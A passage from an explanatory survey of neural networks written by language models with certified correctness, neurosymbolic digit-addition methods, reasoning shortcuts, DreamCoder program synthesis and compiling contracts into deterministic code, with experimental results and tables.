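The shortest-path network needs a different argument, because its input can be a graph of any size. It finds the distance from a starting point to every other point when the connections have whole-number lengths from 1 to 5. Each point stores a "closeness", which starts at 4,096 for the starting point and 0 for the rest. In every round, the network takes the closeness of each of a point's neighbours and subtracts the length of the connection between them. If the largest result exceeds the point's own closeness, it becomes the point's new closeness. A point's distance is 4,096 minus its final closeness.

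The proof is by induction:

1. Before the first round, every closeness is correct for paths with no connections.
2. A program checks that the network's update keeps the larger of two numbers for every pair of values that can occur. There are about 17 million pairs.
3. So if every closeness is correct for paths of up to t connections, it is also correct for t + 1 after the next round.
4. After enough rounds, the network has taken every path into account.

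The proof also shows where the network fails. Closeness can't fall below 0, so the network outputs 4,096 for any distance above 4,096. In a chain where each connection has length 5, the 819th point is 4,095 away and the 820th is 4,100 away. Bhattacharjee and colleagues correctly predicted that the first error would come at the 820th point in this chain, and at the 4,097th in a chain where each connection has length 1.

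Earlier tests on graphs of up to 200 points had found no mistakes. They couldn't have found this one, because the greatest possible distance in such a graph is 199 × 5 = 995.

### What the certificates found

The study covered 15 networks that a language model had written earlier. Twelve give the exact answer for every input in their stated domains. One of these, which gives the day of the week for any date from 1600 to 2399, needed a correction first. The language model had written one constant from memory as 4 instead of 5, so every answer was a day off. Of the remaining three, a US income tax network is within $1.90 of the correct tax for incomes up to $2 million. The other two interpret noisy data, where no exact answer exists, and perform about as well as the best possible rule.

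These 15 were case studies, and a language model might have seen similar circuits before, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues generated 30 new specifications at random: ten checksums, ten routing tables, five calendars with invented week lengths and leap years, and five tax schedules. A fresh session of Claude Opus 5.5 wrote each network and could not run it before submitting. The checksum, routing and calendar networks were all certified exact at the first attempt. The five tax networks were within 11 cents at every whole dollar up to $2 million when tested on one machine, and the team had set a limit of $1. The error bound proves that limit for only one of the five.

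The random numbers rule out recall of a particular network, but the kinds of task are familiar, and the prompt mentioned a table for each digit, which hints at the solution. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller open-weight model, passed 23 of the 30, and 25 when it could think for longer and correct programs that crashed. It was weakest on calendars, passing none the first time and one the second.

The team also measured what ordinary testing would have missed. They took four of the networks, damaged each in 200 ways by changing a single weight, and used the certificates to find which changes produced wrong answers. There were 567 such changes. A test on 20,000 random inputs missed 42 of them:

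| Network | Changes that cause errors | Missed by random tests |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit arithmetic | 186 | 0 |
| Day of the week | 172 | 1 |
| Internet routing | 158 | 29 |
| Luhn checksum | 51 | 12 |

Most of the missed errors affect few inputs. Some routes, for example, cover only a tiny share of all addresses. In the Luhn network, only the number made up of sixteen 9s gives a total of 144, so a random test would almost certainly miss an error there.

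### Why training fails on the checksum

The usual approach to amortized inference would be to generate valid and invalid card numbers and train a network on them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tried this with the same architecture, which they knew could represent the solution, and with one four times as wide. After 10.24 million examples, the networks were right 49.3 to 51.0 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Starting with easier versions of the task made no difference.

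Training fails because part of the rule is useless on its own. For any values of 15 of the 16 digits, exactly one value of the remaining digit makes the number valid. A network that handles only 15 positions correctly therefore predicts no better than one that has learned nothing, so gradient descent has no partial success to build on. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that, across a large family of similar checksums, the gradient contains almost no information about which checksum produced the data. The theorem assumes uniformly random digits and concerns the family as a whole, so it makes the failure on Luhn unsurprising but doesn't strictly imply it.

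Training also fails when the examples leave out part of the rule. The specification for finding the day of the week covers every century, but networks trained on dates between 1900 and 2099 were right on only 6.7 to 15.4 percent of dates in other centuries, about as often as guessing would be.

This comparison gives the written networks an advantage, since only the writer can read the specification. Training did succeed on some tasks, including checking Sudoku grids. The team had claimed that gradient descent could not learn this task, but they withdrew the claim when tuned training reached 100 percent accuracy on every kind of grid they tested.

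### The probability that a policy meets its requirement

When a network controls something, the consequences of its actions matter, as the aircraft networks showed. Gross had two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, write control networks and checked them with Storm, a probabilistic model checker. The explicit model is a Markov decision process, as in ACAS Xu. Starting from the initial state, the software runs the network to get an action, adds every state that action could lead to, and repeats this for each added state until no new ones appear. Because the network determines the action in each of these states, the only remaining uncertainty is in the random transitions between them.

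Storm then calculates the probability of success from equations. Suppose a robot's step reaches the goal with probability 0.8, leaves it where it was with probability 0.1, and drops it into a hole with probability 0.1. If p is the probability that it eventually reaches the goal, then

p = 0.8 + 0.1p

so p is 0.889. Simulating the robot many times would give only an estimate of this number.

The three tasks were crossing a slippery frozen lake, running a taxi with limited fuel, and trading a stock. Each language model wrote three networks for each task. All 18 networks achieved the highest probability of success that any policy can, before the language models received any feedback. On the frozen lake that maximum is 0.822, because even a perfect player sometimes slips into a hole.

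Gross then added a safety requirement that the taxi complete two jobs without carrying a passenger while it had less than 4 units of fuel. One written network met this requirement with probability 1, although it chose the best action in only 37.9 percent of the possible states. The language model then used a list of the network's mistakes to correct the weights. Accuracy rose to 98.4 percent, but the probability of meeting the safety requirement fell to 0.

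Accuracy counts all states equally, including many the taxi never enters. The first network was wrong only in states that didn't matter, while the second made a mistake on the taxi's route. After Storm reported the failure, the language model repaired the second network in one round.

A proof that a network completes one task is also little evidence that it will complete a slightly longer one. When Gross gave six of the taxi networks a third job, four completed it with probability 1 and two with probability 0. The two that failed chose poor actions after the second job, a situation the original requirement did not cover.

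These problems are small, with at most 16,496 states and 32 neurons per layer, but 40 of the language models' 95 answers had the wrong shape, usually because a matrix had one or two rows too many or too few. *WeightBench* (2026), a set of tests for writing network weights, found that language models can write small control networks from scratch but often damage existing networks when they try to fix them.

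### Processors inside language models

Other researchers add exact computation to an existing language model. Sah added circuits for arithmetic on numbers of up to six digits. The circuits occupy extra positions in the list of numbers that passes from layer to layer, so they don't overwrite what the model already uses. The model rescales this list at every layer by a factor that can vary more than 250-fold, so each circuit carries a reference value alongside its data and divides by it to cancel the unknown factor.

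IBM's Granite 4.2, with about 3 billion weights, answered 16 percent of 1,200 problems correctly without the circuits and 97 percent with them. For Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, with about 4 billion weights, the figure rose from 47 to 99.5 percent. Ordinary fine-tuning on 12,800 examples reached 42 percent for Granite and 62 percent for Qwen.

Rounding sets a much lower limit here than in *Spec2Weights*. Language models usually run in bfloat16, which keeps 8 binary digits and so represents every whole number only up to 256. Sah proves that in float32 the error in each carry stays below 0.15, which is too small to change the result. In bfloat16 the bound is 1.43, which is too large to rule out a wrong result, so only tests support the good results in that format.

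An exact circuit also doesn't guarantee that the whole model works correctly. In an early version, the circuit wrote its answers one digit at a time, while Granite normally reads numbers in groups of up to three digits. Granite's score on 60 school mathematics problems fell from 68 to 37 percent. In 18 of the 19 problems it newly got wrong, the circuit had calculated correctly and the language model had misread the result. Writing the answers in Granite's usual groups fixed this.

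These circuits calculate fixed functions and do not run programs, despite the title of Sah's paper. The Qwenputer project went further in 2026, compiling a complete 32-bit processor into additional layers of Qwen 3.5. A successor, QwenPU, can run a small story-writing network on this processor as an ordinary C program. Chawla and Dhiman (2026) calculate in *LM²* that this takes about 25,000 steps of the large model per character of the story.

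Chawla and Dhiman reduced this to one step by compiling a story generator directly into the layers. Each of its hidden neurons outputs only whether a sum has reached a threshold. They trained the generator so that no sum ranges over more than 511, so either the distance above the threshold or the distance below it always fits within the limit of 256. The restriction makes the generator worse at predicting text (1.145 bits per character, compared with 0.894 for the network that QwenPU runs). In the runs they tested, the compiled version produced the same characters as a separate whole-number version of the same network.

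### Objections

Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that a certificate does not show whether the specification is right. A network for an outdated tax schedule would be certified as easily as one for the current schedule. When they found that the figures in their own tax specification had been written from memory, they checked them against the official announcement, and the figures matched. A person has to make this comparison for every specification.

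The 30 new tasks have a related risk. A session of the same family of language models wrote the specifications, the checking program and the reference solutions. If the writer and the checker misread a specification in the same way, the network would pass even though it was wrong. A shared misreading is unlikely when the specification consists of formulas and tables of numbers, but the text of a real tax law is much easier to misread.

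Another objection is that a network gives no warning when an input lies outside its domain. The calendar network returns a weekday for 30 February. The chess network may report a check that doesn't exist if a board has two white kings, and the tax network starts to fail badly for single people at an income of $3,029,200. *Spec2Weights* answers that every network should come with a list of its conditions and a simple guard, such as a program that rejects impossible dates. For shortest paths, the guard flags any answer of 4,096.

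Such guards work only if someone installs them, and they don't cover every condition. If a user runs the shortest-path network in a 16-bit format to save memory, it is wrong from the first connection of length 5, because the format has to round 4,091. The guard isn't triggered because the network's answer is far below 4,096.

The most basic objection is that a few lines of ordinary code could do most of these jobs. Bhattacharjee and colleagues agree that for a rule on its own "the program itself is simpler". They see a use for written networks where the hardware runs only networks, where a larger model combines learned and exact parts, and where researchers need a network whose mechanism they know. Sah's arithmetic circuits are an example of the second use, and Tracr was built for the third. Goworek and colleagues add that methods that work on written networks may not work on trained ones,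 because their internals are so different.

Another possible advantage of writing a network instead of a plain program is that training could then improve it, but the evidence so far is discouraging. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) reports that language models wrote networks that could play new levels of an unpublished game, but a single standard training update destroyed most of one network's ability.

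Writing weights works least well for tasks that nobody knows how to program, which are the tasks where networks are most valuable. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra for a network that recognises handwritten digits, without showing it any images. Astra designed detectors for strokes and loops, and its networks were right about 50 percent of the time. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gives 82 percent accuracy, and training the same network gives 97 percent.

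## Adding handwritten digits, and right answers from wrong symbols

It is hard to write a good rule for recognising handwritten digits, though adding them is simple. Neurosymbolic systems therefore train a neural network to recognise the digits and use an explicit rule to add them. The standard test uses MNIST, a public collection of handwritten digits. During training, the system receives pairs of images and the correct sum for each pair, but is never told which digit each image shows.

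### From two tables to a sum

The network is a classifier that takes one image at a time and outputs a probability for each digit. Suppose, to keep the tables small, that only the digits 0 to 3 occur:

| Digit | First image | Second image |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Four pairs add up to 3: 0 + 3, 1 + 2, 2 + 1 and 3 + 0. The system treats the two images as independent, so it multiplies the probabilities within each pair and adds the results:

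P(sum is 3) = 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.42

This calculation is called weighted model counting. In logic, a "model" of a formula is an assignment of values that makes it true. Here the models are the four pairs, and each is weighted by its probability.

If the correct sum is 3, training adjusts the classifier to raise the probability of that sum above 0.42. *EM-NeSy* (Seibt, De Raedt and Marra, 2026) describes the same step as Bayesian inference. Once the sum is known to be 3, the pair 1 + 2 has a posterior probability of 0.36 / 0.42, or 0.86. The probability that the first image is a 1 therefore rises from 0.6 to 0.86, and the classifier can train on this updated probability as if it were a label. Seibt and colleagues prove that training this way changes the network's weights in the same direction as raising the probability of the sum.

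### Why counting becomes too costly

Two N-digit numbers contain 2N digits, so a program that tries every combination has to consider 10^(2N) possibilities. That is 100 million for two four-digit numbers and 10^30 for two 15-digit numbers. Even if the program considers only pairs with the right total, there can be up to about 10^15 of them for 15-digit numbers. The system also has to repeat the calculation for every training example, because the classifier's probabilities keep changing.

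DeepProbLog, the 2018 programming language that introduced the test, uses knowledge compilation to avoid repeating parts of the sum, but the compiled form can become enormous.

Addition doesn't have to take this much computation. A program that works from right to left needs to store only the probability of a carry. Each column then has 200 cases (100 pairs of digits, with or without a carry), so two 15-digit numbers take about 3,000 steps. The proof for card numbers saved work in the same way. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026) reports that exact compilers also handle long additions efficiently if they process the variables in a suitable order. Addition is therefore mainly a convenient test for general methods. These matter more for rules without such a simple structure, such as those of an ordinary 9 × 9 Sudoku, which no existing compiler can handle.

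### A-NeSI: a network that learns to add probabilities

Van Krieken, Thanapalasingam and colleagues (2022), in *A-NeSI*, replaced the exact count with a second network. This prediction network takes the classifier's tables as input and outputs the probability of each possible sum. Its training examples come from the addition rule:

1. Draw a random table of probabilities for each digit position.
2. Draw a digit from each table.
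3. Add the resulting numbers with the ordinary rule.
4. Adjust the network so that it gives this sum a higher probability when it receives these tables.

This is the same procedure as training on simulated alarms. It needs no images, and the average penalty is smallest when the network outputs the exact weighted model count. The classifier trains at the same time. Its tables for a real pair of images go into the prediction network, and the error in the predicted sum passes back through that network to the classifier.

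Two design choices made this work for long numbers. First, the network predicts the sum one digit at a time. For N = 15 this takes 152 outputs, whereas one output per possible sum would take about 2 × 10^15. Second, the random tables cover a much wider range than the classifier's own. When van Krieken and colleagues used only the classifier's tables, accuracy at N = 15 fell to 0.03 percent. An untrained classifier gives nearly the same table for every image, so the prediction network learned to ignore its input.

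An optional explanation network takes the tables and a sum, and proposes digits that could have produced that sum. A symbolic pruner can remove choices that break the addition rule. It sets their probability to zero and rescales the rest, so every explanation adds up to the predicted sum. If the first digit of the sum is 1, the pruner excludes 9 as the second, because the largest possible sum is 9 + 9 = 18. For a sum of 13, it excludes 0 to 3 as the first digit of the explanation. If the explanation network then chooses 5, only 8 remains for the second digit.

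Van Krieken and colleagues tested A-NeSI on numbers of up to 15 digits. The trained system can produce an answer either by taking the most probable digits and adding them exactly or by using the sum from the prediction network.

| Percentage of sums correct | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 4 | N = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 97.2 | 95.2 | timed out | timed out |
| A-NeSI, exact addition | 97.7 | 96.0 | 92.6 | 75.9 |
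| A-NeSI, prediction network | 97.7 | 96.0 | 92.5 | 54.7 |
| Expected if 99% of digits are correct | 98.0 | 96.1 | 92.3 | 74.0 |

The classifier's errors cause the fall to 75.9 percent. A sum of two 15-digit numbers depends on 30 images, and a classifier that is right 99 percent of the time gets all 30 right in 74 percent of cases. The prediction network's errors cause the further drop to 54.7 percent. With the explanation network, the two figures were 76.8 and 61.8 percent. The prediction network was accurate enough to train the classifier but not to replace the rule, and using the rule at the end takes almost no computation.

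On harder problems, the approximation also interfered with training. In one task, the system had to find the lowest-weight path across a map from the video game Warcraft. A-NeSI found it on 95 percent of 12 × 12 maps but only 17 percent of 30 × 30 maps, probably because errors in the prediction network misdirected the classifier's training. Combining A-NeSI with a noisier but unbiased training signal raised the average on the larger maps to 68 percent. Six of the ten runs exceeded 93 percent, and the others stayed near 25 percent.

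### DPNL: exact answers or guaranteed limits

A-NeSI gives no indication of how far a particular probability is from the exact one. *DPNL* (Valentin, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that does. The search fixes one digit at a time, and a program called an oracle checks whether the remaining digits can still affect the outcome. Suppose the target is 63 and the search has fixed the last digits of the two numbers as 8 and 4. The sum must then end in 2, so the search can discard all 100 choices for the other two digits. If the oracle can't decide, the search fixes another digit. Once the search has resolved every case, it gives the exact probability.

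A version called ApproxDPNL can stop early. It keeps a lower limit, which is the probability of the combinations known to give the target, and an upper limit, which adds the probability of the combinations still undecided. In the small example with a target of 3, suppose the search first resolves the cases in which the first image is a 1. These have a total probability of 0.6, of which 0.36 gives the right sum and 0.24 doesn't, so the answer lies between 0.36 and 0.76. Once the search has also resolved the cases in which the first image is a 2, the limits are 0.40 and 0.60. The exact answer, 0.42 here, always lies between the limits.

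Valentin and colleagues compared the methods with similar, fairly short training:

| Percentage of sums correct | N = 2 | N = 3 | N = 4 | N = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPNL, exact | 91.0 | 87.4 | 83.2 | timed out |
| ApproxDPNL with a time limit | 91.2 | 86.4 | 82.7 | 72.3 |
| A-NeSI, best version | 89.5 | 78.0 | 65.8 | 70.2 |

DPNL does better in the comparison at N = 3 and N = 4, but A-NeSI had reached 92.6 percent at N = 4 in its original, longer training. These figures therefore measure how quickly the systems learn, not how accurate they can become. At N = 8, all the methods trained for longer, and the difference between the averages is small. The standard deviation between runs was about 26 percentage points for ApproxDPNL and 2.5 for A-NeSI, and ApproxDPNL's calculations took about 140 times as long.

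### Where an approximation does harm

*Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* examines approximations within the compiled rule. A compiler usually starts from many small constraints. For addition, there is one for each column:

A + B + carry in = Y + 10 × carry out

Here A and B are the digits in the column and Y is the corresponding digit of the sum. A system can approximate each constraint, approximate the result of combining them, or treat some of them as independent and multiply their probabilities.

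Treating constraints as independent takes the least computation, but the carry out of one column has to equal the carry into the next. Treating the columns as independent means the calculation for one can include a carry that the calculation for the next leaves out. This hurt learning on addition and multiplication, where nearly half of the runs failed. On Sudoku, whose constraints compare the digits directly, the classifier still learned to recognize about 99 percent of the digits with the same shortcut.

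The study's own method, APRICOT, keeps the constraints connected and compresses them. A complete rule is in effect a huge table with a 1 for every allowed combination and a 0 for every other. APRICOT approximates this table with a chain of small matrices. If the squared errors over the whole table add up to at most ε², the resulting probability is wrong by at most ε, whatever the classifier outputs.

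A compressed rule can give an accurate total and still be wrong. There are about 6.67 × 10^21 valid Sudoku grids, and some compressed rules gave nearly this total but were poor at telling valid grids from invalid ones.

### Swapped digits that still add up

These methods are all meant to compute the right probability from the classifier's tables, but none of them tests whether the classifier identified the digits correctly. In *Symbol Correctness in Deep Neural Networks Containing Symbolic Layers*, Bembenek and Murray (2024) call a system output correct on an example if its final answer is right, and symbol correct if the symbols it passes to the rule are right. A system that reads a 3 and a 5 as two 4s is output correct, because the sum is still 8, but it is not symbol correct.

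Such errors can be systematic. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, give an example with the digits 0 to 3, in which every training pair adds up to 3. Suppose the classifier has learned to call every 1 a 2 and every 2 a 1:

| Images | Classifier's digits | System's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 3 (training) | 0 and 3 | 3 | 3 |
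| 1 and 2 (training) | 2 and 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 and 1 (new) | 2 and 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 and 3 (new) | 2 and 3 | 5 | 4 |

The system answers every training example correctly, so more images of the same pairs would not reveal the mistake. This is called a reasoning shortcut, where a system gets the right answers by giving its symbols the wrong meanings. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues gave the first systematic account of reasoning shortcuts in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023).

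In this example, eight ways of assigning the four labels to the four digits fit the training sums, and only one is correct. Telling the system which images are 1s leaves two possible assignments. Takemura and colleagues give four, which is the number if different digits may share a label. The sums 0 + 0 = 0 and 1 + 1 = 2 together would leave only the correct assignment.

The full version of single-digit addition has no such shortcuts if the same classifier processes each image separately. For instance, the training data include pairs of 7s with a sum of 14, and the classifier can get all of these right only by classifying every 7 correctly. A network that processes both images together can still learn a shortcut. It could output 8 and 2 for every pair that adds up to 10, as *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) points out.

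Processing each input separately is not enough for some rules. An exclusive-or rule, for example, outputs 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. Swapping the labels 0 and 1 on both inputs never changes the output, so even unlimited training data can't show which label is which.

### Explanations built on the wrong symbols

One attraction of neurosymbolic systems is that a person can read the symbols and follow the reasoning. In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) point out that an explanation made of these symbols is faithful to the symbolic step but doesn't show how the network produced the symbols. If a system is given images of a 1 and then a 2 and explains its answer as "2 + 1 = 3", it reports its calculation correctly but has misread both images. A-NeSI's pruner would accept this explanation because the digits add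 up. Other tests are needed to find out what the network's internal values represent, such as changing them and observing the effect.

The mistake matters most when someone reuses the classifier. Bembenek and Murray point out that replacing addition with subtraction should produce a working subtraction system without further training. With the swapped labels, the system would calculate 2 − 1 as 1 − 2 and answer −1.

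Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, describe a more serious case. A car must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. A network that labels pedestrians as red lights makes the right decision every time, although its explanation for stopping is wrong. Suppose engineers then use the same network in an emergency vehicle, which may pass a red light if no pedestrian is in the way. The vehicle could drive into a pedestrian while following its rule. A formal proof that it always stops for pedestrians would not help, because the proof would apply only to what the network labels as a pedestrian.

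### Which remedies work

A solver can look for some shortcuts before training. Takemura and colleagues turn the training sums into constraints and search for a second assignment of labels that satisfies them all. The answer can depend on whether different digits may share a label. For the sums 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4, only the correct assignment works if each digit must have its own label. If digits may share labels, a classifier could label 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3 and still get every sum right. The search is exact, but the problem is coNP-complete, so it may take too long for large sets of constraints.

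The most direct remedy is to label some of the symbols. In the four-digit example, labels for the 0s and 1s are enough. A version that needs less labelling gives the network a few labelled examples of each symbol, called prototypes, and classifies each new image by its similarity to them. This works if images with the same meaning form clear groups in the network's internal representation.

Another option is to train on a second task that uses the same symbols. If the system also had to predict the product of the two digits, the number of possible assignments in the four-digit example would fall from eight to four, because 0 × 3 and 1 × 2 are different. But 1 × 2 equals 2 × 1, so the system could still swap 1 and 2. In a similar example, the 2025 review by Marconato and colleagues incorrectly says that predicting both the sum and the product of 4 and 5, and of 3 and 2, leaves only the correct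 labels. Exchanging 4 with 5 changes neither result. Adding a label for which digit is larger would determine the order.

Remedies that need no extra labels are less reliable. One requires the network to redraw the images from its symbols. This discourages it from assigning the same symbol to two different digits, because the symbol wouldn't determine which digit to draw. It doesn't prevent the network from swapping the symbols for two digits, since each digit would still have its own symbol.

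The review lists ten remedies and the tests researchers have run on them. Labelled symbols and prototypes prevented shortcuts on digit addition and on two sets of artificial images with logical rules. Researchers had also tested four remedies, including these two, on real driving scenes, and none prevented shortcuts there.

If a shortcut can't be removed, the system's output could at least show uncertainty about the symbols, but the usual assumption that symbols are independent prevents this. Suppose the training data can't distinguish 1s from 2s, and a classifier reflects this by giving each label a probability of 0.5 for both images in a pair showing a 1 and a 2. As with the two possible short circuits in the electronic filter, treating the labels as independent wastes half of the probability, here on 1 + 1 and 2 + 2, so the correct sum of 3 gets only 0.5. A classifier that labels the digits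 with certainty, whether correctly or swapped, gives the correct sum a probability of 1, so training favours unjustified confidence.

*A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) lists three ways to restore the uncertainty. A system can represent the joint probability of the symbols, so that "1 and 2" and "2 and 1" each get 0.5. It can add a training penalty that favours an even spread over the possible assignments. Or it can combine several networks trained to differ from one another. If those networks give the same sums but different digits, a user knows not to trust the digits, even without labelled images. Agreement on the digits is weaker evidence that they are right, because all the networks may have learned the same shortcut.

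## DreamCoder and later systems that guess programs and then run them

In the digit-addition systems, a person writes the rule and the network learns only to read the symbols. *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that has to find the rule. It receives a few input-output examples, such as [1 2 3] → [2 4 6], and searches for a program that turns each input into its output.

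In the explicit model, the likelihood is 1 if the program gives the right output for every example and 0 otherwise. The prior favours programs that are short when written with the functions in a library. Testing a candidate is quick, but the number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length, so finding a good one is slow.

DreamCoder speeds up the search by repeating three steps, which extend the wake-sleep algorithm:

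1. Wake: search for programs that solve the training tasks, starting with those to which a neural network gives the highest probability. Keep up to five solutions for each task.
2. Abstraction: look for code that the solutions have in common, and add it to the library as new functions.
3. Dreaming: train the network to predict solutions from examples, using both solved tasks and imagined ones.

The abstraction step stores the results of past searches as readable code, and the dreaming step stores them as network weights.

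### How a new function shortens the search

Suppose one task is to double every number in a list and another is to subtract 1 from every number. With only basic functions, the doubling program has to return an empty list if the list is empty. Otherwise, it doubles the first number, calls itself to double the rest, and puts the first result in front of the second. In DreamCoder's language, this program takes 14 choices of a function, constant or variable, and the subtraction program takes 13.

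The programs differ only in their arithmetic, but the arithmetic sits in the middle of the code they share. DreamCoder therefore rewrites each program in many equivalent forms, about 10^14 in this example, which it stores compactly in a graph of a million nodes. One of the forms separates the arithmetic, f, from everything else:

map(f, list) = an empty list, if list is empty; otherwise f(first number), followed by map(f, the rest)

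The solutions then become "map z + z" and "map z − 1", which take four choices each. Defining `map` takes 12, so the total falls from 27 to 20, and each further solution that uses `map` saves more. DreamCoder adds a function to the library if doing so makes the library and the solutions shorter overall.

In the preprint of the paper, Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020) estimate the difficulty of a search as roughly breadth^depth. Depth is the size of the program, and breadth is the number of likely options at each choice. If there are ten options at first, the doubling task might change like this:

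| | Depth | Breadth | Programs to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic functions | 14 | 10 | 10^14 |
| With `map` in the library | 4 | 11 | about 15,000 |
| With `map` and a network that leaves three likely options | 4 | 3 | 81 |

New functions can build on earlier ones. On a set of 218 list problems, half of them for training, DreamCoder learned to filter a list, then used filtering to find the largest number, then learned to find the nth largest, and finally to sort lists. It found the sorting program, which uses five function calls, in less than ten minutes. Written in the original functions, the program needs 32 calls, and a brute-force search would take more than 10^72 years to find it.

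### Removing the library or the network

DreamCoder usually has only 100 to 200 training tasks, too few to train a large network, so it runs random programs from the library to create as many imagined tasks as it needs. A random program may be needlessly complicated, such as x + 0 where x would do. DreamCoder therefore searches for the most probable program that solves each imagined task, and trains the network to predict that program. In a small test with 0, 1 and addition, this reduced the rate of pointless additions of zero from 31.9 to 2.5 percent.

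Ellis and colleagues tested one version of DreamCoder without library learning and another without the neural network. The full system solved nearly 100 percent of new tasks in drawing pictures with a simulated pen and in planning towers of blocks, while neither reduced version passed 60 percent. No alternative did better than the full system in any of the six domains compared.

One task shows what library learning and the neural network each contribute. Given five prices such as $5.70 and $3.40, the full system inferred a pattern that generates new prices such as $2.40. Without library learning, the pattern allowed any character in place of the decimal point and generated "$5=50". Without the network, the pattern allowed any number of digits and generated "$873.30".

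A person can read DreamCoder's library to see which concepts the system uses. After training on 60 formulas from physics and mathematics, DreamCoder had a general inverse-square law in its library, and used it for both Newton's law of gravitation and Coulomb's law of electric force. Across five runs, it solved an average of 84.3 percent of the formulas, and 93.3 percent in the best run. Some learned functions are harder to interpret, and reading the library doesn't show why the network favours one function over another for a particular task.

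### What a few examples can't settle

DreamCoder runs every candidate on the task's examples. This per-answer check is exact for those examples, but many programs can pass it and still differ on other inputs. A list task from DreamCoder's predecessor, which Ellis, Morales and colleagues present in *Library Learning for Neurally-Guided Bayesian Program Induction*, has three examples:

- [4 3 2 1] → [4 3]
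- [1 2 3 4] → [3 4]
- [7 2 3] → [7 3]

The system's program keeps every number greater than 2. A program that removes every 1 and 2 also passes. Given [0 5], the first returns [5] and the second returns [0 5]. Adding [0 5] → [5] as a fourth example would rule out the second program, but not one that removes every 0, 1 and 2, which would wrongly keep −1. However many examples there are, some other program will fit them all. The system uses its prior to choose the shortest program, which is often the one the user meant, but running it on the examples can't confirm that it is.

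The library also depends on which solutions the search happened to find. *Synthesizing DSLs for Few-Shot Learning* (2025) avoids this dependence by searching directly for a library in which every task has some solution. *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (2026) studies how to build a library one task at a time when future tasks are unknown.

Language models have learned from large collections of code, so they can often guess a useful program without a specially trained search network. *Chemical classification program synthesis using generative artificial intelligence* describes a language model that writes programs to classify chemicals and revises them over several rounds. For one class of chemicals, the first program scored 0.89, and the score then rose gradually apart from one setback. A chemist can read every version and the reason for each change.

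### Translating a contract once

Many rules exist only as ordinary text. In *Accurate Legal Reasoning at Scale*, Sójka and Kowalczyk (2026) use a language model to translate a contract into a program once, and a deterministic engine then applies the program to every transaction. They call this "amortized intelligence", and it produces explicit code instead of a network.

The code consists of sequences of steps, if-then conditions, tables of ranges and pricing formulas. To price a shipment, a small language model selects the relevant clauses and passes the facts to the engine. The engine calculates the price and records every condition, bracket and intermediate result, so an auditor can follow the calculation. The model then puts the result into words.

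Sójka and Kowalczyk work for Delos AI, and their system has handled real billing for over a year. They tested it on 400 synthetic events under four real agreements. The correct answers came from a separate program based on interpretations by lawyers and other experts. For comparison, language models read the full contract again for each event. The most accurate was OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with medium reasoning effort:

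| Agreement | Branches and price brackets | GPT-5.2 | Compiled contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy supply | 1 | 99% | 100% |
| Municipal services | 3 | 95% | 100% |
| Health insurance | 5 | 91% | 100% |
| Logistics | 76 | 46% | 98% |
| All four | | 82.8% | 99.5% |

Compiling the contract barely changed accuracy on the single energy formula, but it more than doubled accuracy on logistics. The language models rarely made arithmetic mistakes. In 71 percent of their errors, they calculated with the wrong variable or under the wrong condition, such as charging one weight class at another's rate. The compiled system also used about a tenth as many tokens as GPT-5.2 to process the events, not counting the initial translation of the contract.

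GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025, so newer models would probably do better. Sójka and Kowalczyk also acknowledge that giving the language models only the relevant clauses would have made a stronger comparison.

The compiled system made two errors, both because the small language model selected the wrong clause for one event and left out some of the facts for another. The engine can't correct these mistakes because it calculates with whatever it receives.

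### Checking facts before the solver uses them

*CPUNeSy* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by checking what a language model may add to a solver's stored facts and rules. In an example from Chinese contract law, Chen and Zhou sign a subscription form agreeing to enter into a service contract within thirty days. Chen then refuses without cause, and the question is whether Zhou can claim damages.

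The language model proposes four facts: the document is a subscription form, it provides for a future contract, its parties and subject can be determined, and Chen refuses to conclude the main contract. The solver then applies three legal rules:

1. The facts about the form make it a preliminary contract.
2. Chen's refusal therefore breaches the duty to conclude the main contract.
3. Zhou may therefore claim damages.

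The language model reads the story twice, and the system gives no answer if the readings disagree. A source checker compares each proposed fact with the text, and another program checks each inference against the rules. The language model can't propose "Chen breached a duty" as a fact, because only the rules may produce that conclusion.

Li and colleagues later tested this last restriction on recorded data. They took 120 cases in which the correct answer was no and added the opposite conclusion to the facts. The check rejected all 120 additions, while a solver without the check accepted them all. In the main experiments, the restriction on which kinds of fact the language model should propose was only an instruction in the prompt, and no program enforced it.

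On 240 legal questions, half of them with a missing link in the argument, the language model was right 84.6 percent of the time when it reasoned in words and 87.9 percent when it also had the relevant rules. Adding the solver raised accuracy to 98.8 percent. With the restricted facts and two readings, the system withheld seven answers and got the other 233 right, an accuracy of 97.1 percent. The difference between 98.8 and 97.1 percent could be chance, so most of the improvement in accuracy came from the solver.

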